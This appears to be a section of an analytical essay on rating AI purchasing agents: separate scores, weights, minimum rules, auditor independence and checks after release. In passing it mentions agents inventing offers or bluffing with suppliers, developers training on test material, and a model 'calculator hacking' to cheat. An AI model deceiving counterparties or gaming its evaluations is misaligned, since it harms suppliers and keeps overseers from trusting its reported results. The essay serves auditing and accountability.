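Companies can study a rater's criteria, but a developer can train a model on the test itself. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest that auditors plant "canary" data in their tests to help detect later whether a model was trained on them.

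### Separate scores, user weights and minimum rules

A rater could publish separate scores instead of a composite. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They average the first three groups into an overall score but leave safety out, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Even a separate safety score can hide how often an agent breaks rules and how badly. One such score multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits serious violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks. A profile of the purchasing agent should therefore report the frequency and severity of its violations separately.

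An AI agent's results should be published as a profile, even if busy buyers won't read a dozen numbers. A buyer who wants a single number can calculate one from the profile, but nobody can recover the profile from a single number. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Digital Trust Council, which advocates certification, calls for standardised results that allow buyers to rank AI systems. It cites LEED, a rating system for green buildings that gives partial credit for energy, water, materials and other criteria, and then awards one of four levels. LEED is easy to use, but partial credit lets a building make up for wasting water by using good materials.

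Buyers can apply their own weights. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a similar approach in research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to design AI for people with different values. Some of this research lets each group set its own target for an AI system instead of merging everyone's values into a single target.

A rater can help buyers compare agents without choosing the weights. Suppose agent X scores 90 for honesty and 40 for avoiding polluters, while agent Y scores 50 and 70. X has the higher overall score for anyone who gives honesty more than three-sevenths of the weight, or about 43%. If the rater publishes that threshold, buyers only have to decide whether they would give honesty more or less weight than that.

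User-chosen weights have a serious weakness for rating public-interest conduct. If a furniture maker uses an agent to buy from sawmills, for example, the sawmills bear the consequences of the agent's conduct, but the furniture maker can give them a weight of zero. Raters could publish a second ranking that uses weights chosen by suppliers, but no one would have to act on it.

Data collection can also leave out some values before anyone sets a weight. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) argues that the choice of rating scale and the handling of disagreement can preserve or suppress people's differing values. If four of ten sawmill owners say a message misled them and the tester records only the majority's answer, the data won't show that anyone felt misled. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends reporting how a model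 behaves towards particular groups as well as what the majority prefers. A profile could then show, for example, that an agent is fair to large sawmills but not to small ones.

Minimum rules would protect suppliers regardless of the buyer's weights. A rater would check whether each agent keeps to a short list of rules, such as never inventing an offer or exceeding its spending limit, instead of ranking agents. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, argues that a non-negotiable minimum should come before any accommodation of different values, and acknowledges that this rules out "a vast array of actual human preferences".

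Critics can therefore object that whoever writes the floor imposes their own values on others. This objection is strong against a long list of rules but much weaker against a rule that bans invented offers. A furniture maker may want its own agent to bluff, but it also sells chairs to retailers whose agents could bluff in return, so it has a reason to accept the rule. The floor also treats all agents that pass as equal, so it works better alongside a profile than in place of one.

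No test can prove that an agent never breaks a rule. If an agent invents no offers in 500 test negotiations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 100,000 real negotiations, that would be about 600 invented offers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so the method can forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the scale of the test. A vendor without such a forecast should claim "below 0.6% in testing" rather than "never".

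### A required core and open methods

Raters could all report on a few required categories and choose the rest themselves. For purchasing agents, the required categories might be honesty towards suppliers, payment times and harm to third parties. This is stricter than the shared categories that Berg and colleagues want for ESG ratings, which would organise raters' scores without requiring them to cover anything. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* supports some convergence, arguing that a public evaluation standard can't preserve every disagreement forever and that the standard's legitimacy depends on a fair procedure for settling them.

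Vendors will probably concentrate on the core and neglect everything else. Papakonstantinou and colleagues already see this in AI regulation, where companies treat the legal minimum as the goal. A core also favours whoever writes it. Of the ten AI governance schemes Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared, only UNESCO's gave the people most affected a substantial voice, so sawmill owners would need a seat on the committee.

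On balance, it still seems worth having a small core of facts that every rater must report but may weight as it chooses. Without that core, each rater can leave out whatever its customers would rather not see, and scope divergence will be as large for agents as it is for companies.

Published methods and raw results would let others check the scores. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work in enough detail for another auditor to reproduce it. They also recommend pre-registration, which means recording the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. A vendor could then no longer commission ten tests and publish only the best one without anyone noticing.

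But a developer can train on a published test, and negotiation logs contain customers' prices. A workable compromise is to publish the method and last year's scenarios, keep this year's scenarios private, and let a second auditor see the raw logs in confidence. Outsiders would then have to trust the two auditors, which is better than trusting the vendor.

Candor may also put a vendor at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives a roadmap to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it, while a company that says little avoids these risks. The 14 invented offers in the table would look bad if a rival published no such figure. Retailers or other large buyers could remove this disadvantage by demanding the same figures from every vendor.

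### Several raters and checks after release

Raters can catch one another's mistakes only if they don't make the same ones, so they should use different scenarios and different AI judges. They should also publish their results separately, because an average would hide a case where two raters found no bluffing and the third found a lot.

Vendors would probably pay these raters, and Brundage and colleagues think a fee that doesn't depend on the result isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work. They note that other fields treat a client who provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. Auditors of the most advanced AI companies could find that limit hard to meet, because there are so few such companies. Brundage and colleagues call for standard contracts and for payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit.

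Results from tests before release also need to be checked against what the agent does afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to predict the behaviour of the company's models. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release.

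For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard test made of deliberately difficult prompts. Overall, though, the method did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Its worst miss was calculator hacking, a form of cheating that the researchers predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found in 35.2.

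The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved unrealistically. This is a problem for rating a purchasing agent, which uses tools constantly. The main study also covered only ChatGPT conversations and excluded business customers. Outsiders may still be able to use the method, because predictions based on a public collection of chats were weaker but informative.

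Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. His doubt applies most to stopping harm as it happens. An auditor can check a claim afterwards by drawing 1,000 negotiations from last month's logs and comparing every rival offer the agent mentioned with the quotes the firm had received. This check doesn't depend on the agent's speed or reasoning, but it does require access to the logs. The vendor or the furniture maker holds them and could refuse to share them, or delete some. Sawmills have their own copies of the messages, which an auditor could use to find gaps.

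### The case against any label

A sceptic might accept all this and still argue that having no label is better than having a weak one, because a purchasing manager who sees a label may stop reading the agent's messages. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

Studies disagree on whether labels increase trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews several, including a 2024 study that found AI certification labels had no effect. Seals on shopping websites did raise customers' trust. A 2020 study found that labels increase trust only in products below a certain level of trustworthiness. If the same is true of AI agents, a badge would help the worst vendors most.

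Without a label, buyers must rely on developers' own claims, which are often thin. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents in their index came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. They invited the developers to correct the entries, and only four sent substantive comments. Most of the agents do not, by default, disclose to outsiders that they are AI, so people negotiating with one may not know that it is software.

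Papakonstantinou and colleagues add an economic argument based on George Akerlof's work on the "market for lemons". When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims, and careful sellers can't charge more for their care. The researchers cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

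These replies show that buyers need independent information, but they don't justify a badge with weak criteria. Such a badge gives buyers little more information than the vendor's own claim, and it is more dangerous because it looks independent. A result such as "14 invented offers in 2,000 negotiations" avoids this problem even if few people read it, because anyone who doubts it can repeat the test.

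Buyers may be able to get such results without a badge. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how companies protect customer data, spread because business customers began requiring it of their suppliers. The furniture maker could write a maximum rate of invented offers into its contract with the vendor and require test results every time the agent changes. The sawmill has no contract with the vendor, so it would learn the results only if the furniture maker also required the vendor to publish them.
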